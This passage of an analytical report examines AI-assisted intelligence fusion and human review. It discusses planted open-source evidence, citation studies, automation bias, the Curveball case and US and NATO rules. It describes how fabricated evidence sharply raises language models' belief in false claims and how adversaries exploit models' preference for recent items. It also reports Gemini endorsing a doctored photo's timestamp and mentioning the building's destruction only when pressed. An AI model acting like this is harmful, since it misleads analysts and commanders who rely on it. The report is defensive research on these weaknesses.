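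Models might be more useful at the start of the procedure, for generating hypotheses. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested this with 988 cases from six fields, including accident investigation and computer failures. They rebuilt each case from a finished report by removing its conclusions, then asked 15 models what might explain the remaining facts. Another model compared the answers in pairs for qualities such as grounding in the facts and breadth. Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those drawn from the original expert reports, and hypotheses from the other 12 models ranked below them. The effect of giving models structured analytic techniques varied by model. Evidence written by an adversary differs from evidence about a crashed server, but the result suggests that a good model could at least remind an analyst of a missing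 hypothesis.

Rating the cells is riskier, because the model has to read what the adversary wrote. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model invent evidence for false claims while others criticised and rewrote it until it contained no obvious error. Seven models then rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without the evidence to 3.91 with it. Across the models, belief in the false claims rose by 93 percent on average. In 29 percent of cases, the fabricated evidence also turned cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, into riskier advice. Human experts judged 89.5 percent of the invented evidence credible, so people might not have done much better.

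Attaching NATO grades to the items would help only if the model uses them. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on artificial cases in which numbers and written summaries pointed to different conclusions. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit reliability labels. An adversary who can keep publishing articles can therefore ensure that the most recent one is its own.

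Wan and colleagues also tried something close to a deception hypothesis for machines. Before the main model sees the evidence, a second model infers why someone might have fabricated it and passes on a warning. This consistently reduced the shift in belief and led to more cautious advice. The idea makes sense for evidence that nobody can check directly, which is most of what the port staff has. However, all 4,800 claims in the test collection were false, so a model that suspected everything would also have done well. An intelligence staff would need to know how often the warning appears beside an honest report of a real battery.

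## What human review catches and what it misses

In analytic review, a human analyst checks grades, evidence or conclusions before anyone uses them. Almost every plan for AI in intelligence includes it, but few people have tested whether it works on planted material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible practice. It cites one directly relevant test, in which ten experts judged adversarial threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if the experts had only the wording to go on, because a language model can imitate the wording of a genuine report. Review is most likely to help when the analyst knows something that isn't in the text.

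### Where an analyst can step in

An analyst can step in when the staff grades a source, when a filter flags an item, when the staff compares hypotheses, and at final sign-off.

Ownership is the most useful thing to know about a new source. Software can look up when somebody registered a website and which company hosts it, but registration records often hide the owner's name. An analyst might recognise a contact address from an earlier campaign, or have a secret report that the company behind the three port websites belongs to the adversary's intelligence service. A fusion system that handles only open material cannot contain that report. The analyst's judgement also applies to everything the site publishes later, unless somebody sells the site or breaks into it, so it is worth half an hour's work.

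Once a filter has flagged an item, the analyst can ask people about it. In the port case, a ten-minute call to the newspaper's editor might reveal that the story came from one of the websites, so the four reports would count as one. A call to a dock worker could settle more. But calls may show the adversary what the headquarters is interested in, and whoever answers may be lying or frightened.

Local knowledge is sometimes all an analyst needs to spot a fake. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, investigators from the human-rights organisation WITNESS describe a doctored picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, with a false timestamp of October 2025. Google's Gemini model confirmed the time from the shadows and street activity. The building had burned down in July, but Gemini mentioned this only after the testers asked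 whether the picture matched the building's present state. Inspecting the site can also expose a fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-generated picture of a damaged bridge in Lancaster that spread after a small earthquake in December 2025. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late.

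When the staff compares hypotheses, an analyst can bring in classified reporting. An intercepted radio message from the battery's inland garrison on Tuesday would count heavily against the claim that the battery had moved. An experienced analyst may also know that such units send a survey party ahead, and that nobody saw one. But a competent adversary can also feed the same story to an informant.

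The officer who signs the assessment knows what depends on it, such as whether the flights can wait a day for another satellite picture. That knowledge helps the officer decide how much certainty the headquarters needs, but it is not evidence about the battery. This officer also has the least time, usually sees a finished paragraph with citations, and has to send the work back to reopen the question.

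### A day's workload

Suppose a fusion system collects 100,000 items a day, and an adversary planted 50 of them. A filter flags 90 percent of the planted items and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Planted | Honest | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 4,998 | 5,043 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,952 | 94,957 |
| All | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged items are planted. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 420 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of more than 50 analysts. One analyst can check 96 items in a shift, and on average fewer than one of them is planted. An analyst who marked every item honest without reading it would be right more than 99 percent of the time. People also tend to miss the things they are searching for more often when those things are rare.

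A flag multiplies the odds that an item is planted by 18, because the filter flags 90 percent of planted items and 5 percent of honest ones, but those odds start at about 1 to 2,000. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.5 percent would leave about 545 flags, which would take 45 hours to check, and 8 percent of them would be right. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest item in 2,200. The automatic filters described earlier wrongly flag honest items far more often than that.

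Deliberate false alarms, like those in the threat-intelligence experiment, would add to the staff's workload. If adversaries sent a thousand a day and the filter caught 900, reviewing the other 100 would take another 75 hours a day.

Checking every flag is therefore a poor use of analysts. Most planted items never reach an answer that anyone acts on, so the staff can ignore them unless it uses its collection to train a model. The staff could instead review new sources and the documents behind consequential judgements. If 60 new sources appear each day and the headquarters makes 20 such judgements, each resting on ten documents, the staff would review 60 sources and up to 200 documents a day.

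| What analysts check | Checks a day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged item | 5,040 | 5 | 420 |
| New sources | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Documents behind consequential judgements | 200 | 30 | 100 |

Checking both new sources and key documents takes less than a third of the time and allows half an hour per item, enough for a phone call. Planted documents should also be more common in that set of 200, because the adversary writes them to match the questions a headquarters asks. The set will include any of the five unflagged plants that influenced an answer. Analysts can still use the flags to choose which of the 200 documents to check first.

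A reviewer who reads only the documents that the system cites won't see the ones it left out. If retrieval dropped the caption of the satellite picture, the four remaining documents would all agree, and a reviewer might spend half an hour on each without noticing that anything was missing. Reviewers should spend some of the saved time on a separate search for evidence against the answer, preferably in a collection that the system does not rank.

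### How well people check

Analysts are not especially good at spotting fakes by eye. In 2024, Kamali's team showed real photographs and AI-generated images to 32 US government intelligence analysts, with no time limit. Before training, the analysts were right about 72 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent that members of the public scored on a larger pool of the same images. They recognised about 78 percent of the generated images but only 67 percent of the real ones. A 30-minute lesson raised overall accuracy by 9 points. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. The 4-point gain on generated images could have been due to chance.

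Reviewers with those scores would reject 35 of the 45 planted items that the filter flagged, along with about 1,650 honest ones. Training would cut the number of honest items rejected to about 950. These are rough estimates, because half the pictures in the experiment were fake, and analysts who see one fake in a hundred would probably be less suspicious.

Soldiers seem less inclined to follow bad AI advice than one might fear. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people who had attended university in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, randomly right or wrong and attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong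 answer 3.9 percent of the time and the other group 9 percent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for background, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that figure looks misleading. For the cadets, it was 229 of 516 rounds, and if about half of those rounds carried correct advice, they "rejected" it nearly nine times in ten. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so many were probably right already and had nothing to change.

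Cadets in the experiment changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. This difference makes sense only if the tests covered the problem at hand, which for a fusion system includes planted documents. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. These errors matter most here because the five planted items that pass the filter arrive with no warning.

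A larger experiment with serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), also found more distrust than over-trust. According to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system were reluctant to accept the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations reduced that reluctance. Press reports that Israeli officers approved real targets in as little as 20 seconds suggest over-trust, but Kahn and colleagues consider those reports likely incorrect.

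So there is little sign that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But distrusting a recommendation doesn't identify which of its sources is false, and a staff that distrusts everything will also dismiss the true warning about a battery.

### What showing the sources does

Official rules rely heavily on citations, but experiments on how well citations work have had mixed results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. To help them check, each participant got either the full article, three passages chosen by a search, or another AI's explanation. The last column below is calculated from the study's averages for accuracy and acceptance.

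| Help | Seconds per check | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 60% |

People who read the AI's explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors, yet they were as confident as the others. The model that wrote the explanations was told to justify the answer, though it sometimes disputed the answer anyway. Explanations that gave both sides might do less harm. For answers that summarised several points, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation.

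*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested sources and explanations together on 308 people, who answered obscure yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. Without sources or an explanation, they agreed with the AI's wrong answers 78 percent of the time. Links to sources lowered this to 68 percent, while an explanation alone raised it to 83 percent. But 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, versus 24 percent for those who did not.

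Citations can also lead people to trust an answer without checking it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they carried citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. One citation raised trust as much as five did. Participants checked under 10 percent of the cited answers.

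Professionals may read more than paid volunteers, but they are also tempted to skip the reading. When six American intelligence analysts tried the document tool in *VisPile* (2025), one praised its "features for not reading documents".

These studies probably overstate how much citations help against an adversary. The linked pages in the studies were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the AI's mistake. But at the port, the linked pages would match the AI's answer. To judge the claim, the analyst needs to know the site's age, who owns it and where its story appeared earlier. A review screen should show those facts beside each passage and leave out the model's argument for its answer until the analyst has formed a view.

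### Time pressure and stakes

Time pressure seems to make errors larger, though not always more frequent. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time limits did not raise that rate, but they made experts rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

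Higher stakes do not necessarily make people better at catching errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over their decisions when more depended on them, yet tended to accept more wrong advice. Habit may also weaken review. Defense One (2026) reports Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. It also quotes a researcher who warns that the models' step-by-step style can discourage experienced analysts from following hunches, which often help them notice unusual cases.

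Some results are more encouraging for a system that sends hard cases to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points on the questions the AI got right and did not lower it on the others. However, this method depends on the AI having low confidence. A system that has read four agreeing articles about a battery may have high confidence, and then it will not send the case to a person.

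### Curveball

Human reviewers can also miss a fabricated story even when no AI is involved. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. His story helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to study the intelligence failure, reported in 2005 on how the story had survived so many checks.

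The American collectors knew little about their source. The Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. German officials would not let Americans question him. The one American official who met him before the war, a doctor, had doubts afterward. In autumn 2002 a German officer warned the CIA that he might be a fabricator, but the CIA's weapons analysts continued to defend him.

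Evidence against the story did not lead analysts to reject it either. Satellite pictures of one site showed a wall across the route the trucks would have used. According to the commission, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. They suspected the genuine evidence instead of the source. A staff that wanted to believe in the battery could dismiss the picture of the empty quay in the same way.

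Curveball also appeared to have support. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations in February 2003 that four sources had described the mobile plants. One of the other three was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had not recalled his report, so it reappeared in finished intelligence, including the October 2002 national estimate. Another of the four later withdrew his claim. The CIA first interviewed Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reporting that May.

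Software could have prevented at least one of these mistakes. If the fabrication notice had been linked to the defector's report, a database could have marked every document that cited the report. But software would not have obtained an interview with Curveball, and a language model would probably have rated his technical detail as highly as the analysts did.

### The rules

American agencies have since tightened their standards. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which sets analytic standards, dates from 2007 and has been in roughly its current form since 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Factors to consider include access, motivation, bias, and possible denial and deception. Analysts must also explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and examine alternatives. The directive also requires agencies to evaluate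 their own products against these standards.

ICD 206 requires citations in the analytic products that agencies distribute. It also encourages a source summary statement, in which the analyst assesses the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and explains which matter most. In the port case, the analyst could use this statement to note that the four reports probably share one origin, which the NATO code has no way to record.

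Both directives govern the finished product, and neither requires anyone to review the grade that software gave an article or the passages that retrieval left out.

NATO's doctrine puts human judgement earlier, when staff grade each report and then interpret it. NATO wrote it for staffs who did that work themselves, and they could not keep up with 100,000 items a day. The principles for responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in 2021 require humans to remain responsible for what AI applications do, but do not specify how much checking that takes.

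Newer guidance deals with AI more directly. A White House framework of October 2024 forbids national security agencies to distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning telling readers so. The Biden administration issued the framework, and the next administration soon began to revise Biden's AI policy. The rule is also weak because an agency could argue that one hurried human approval means a product no longer rests "solely" on AI. ODNI's standard for citing AI judgements helps readers trace them, but again only after someone has written the product.

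International texts are more explicit about over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 draft from the United Nations group on autonomous weapons that would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce it. Both documents concern military systems, particularly weapons, rather than poisoned open sources. None of these rules sets a minimum time for a check or a maximum number of checks per analyst, although the workload figures suggest such limits would matter a great deal.

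### A person at every decision, or audits

Many people want a human to check every consequential judgement, partly for the reviewer's knowledge and partly so that someone is responsible for the result. In a 2026 podcast for the US Army War College's War Room, Kelly Ihme and Michael Moore argue for a professional training pipeline for open-source analysts, and Moore, a naval intelligence officer, warns that adversaries are polluting AI platforms. *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how soldiers may unconsciously shift accountability to a system that sounds authoritative. A named person who must answer for the judgement has a motive to resist that shift.

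Others argue that volume and speed make human review a formality. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that human judgement risks becoming procedural when AI produces recommendations faster than people can question them. That could be a reason to slow the system down, but some see it as a reason to rely less on late human intervention. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls late human overrides the "least trustworthy" way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information incomplete. Kahn's team cites a 1988 case in which the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

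There is also some evidence that machines can do the work better. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Air Force experiment in autumn 2025 that compared AI tools from half a dozen companies with American, Canadian and British personnel. At least one tool produced more plans in less time and with fewer errors. The problems were hypothetical, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI tools would handle inputs that an enemy has written.

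Sceptics of human review have a stronger case when the pace is high. If each of the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran campaign had rested on ten documents, and each document had taken half an hour to check, the checking would have taken 5,000 hours, or more than ten days without sleep for a targeting cell of 20. Staffs can check fixed targets such as runways months in advance, but they can't do that for a battery that has just moved.

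Random audits of unflagged items are unlikely to find what the filter misses when planted items are rare. Suppose 5 of the day's 94,957 unflagged items are planted and auditors check a random sample of 1,000. The check takes 83 hours and has about a 5 percent chance of finding even one planted item, so an audit that finds nothing is almost no evidence that the filter works.

Auditors can learn more by planting their own fabrications. If a test team slips 100 false articles into the stream and the filter flags 90, the true detection rate for articles of that kind is probably between 83 and 94 percent. The team can also send the articles to human reviewers without telling them and count how many they catch. Test articles must stay out of real assessments, and they will resemble what the team imagines an adversary would write. Since adversaries will change their methods and run slow campaigns,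 the team should often vary its own methods and include slow campaigns in its tests.

The two positions are closest on cases like the port, where there are few judgements and someone has time to make a call. They differ most over fast targeting, where the choice depends on what the reviewer can add. An officer with a radio intercept or a second satellite picture can overturn a planted story in a minute. An officer who has only the AI's summary adds nothing but formal approval and delay, and would do more good by checking the sources the week before. Sometimes the headquarters can also act first and check later. Rerouting the flights uses fuel and time, while ignoring a real battery could lead to the loss of an aircraft, so a commander might reasonably reroute on Thursday and let the analysts keep working. However, if the adversary planted the story to move those flights, rerouting them gives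 it what it wanted, and the analysts need to find that out before it tries again.
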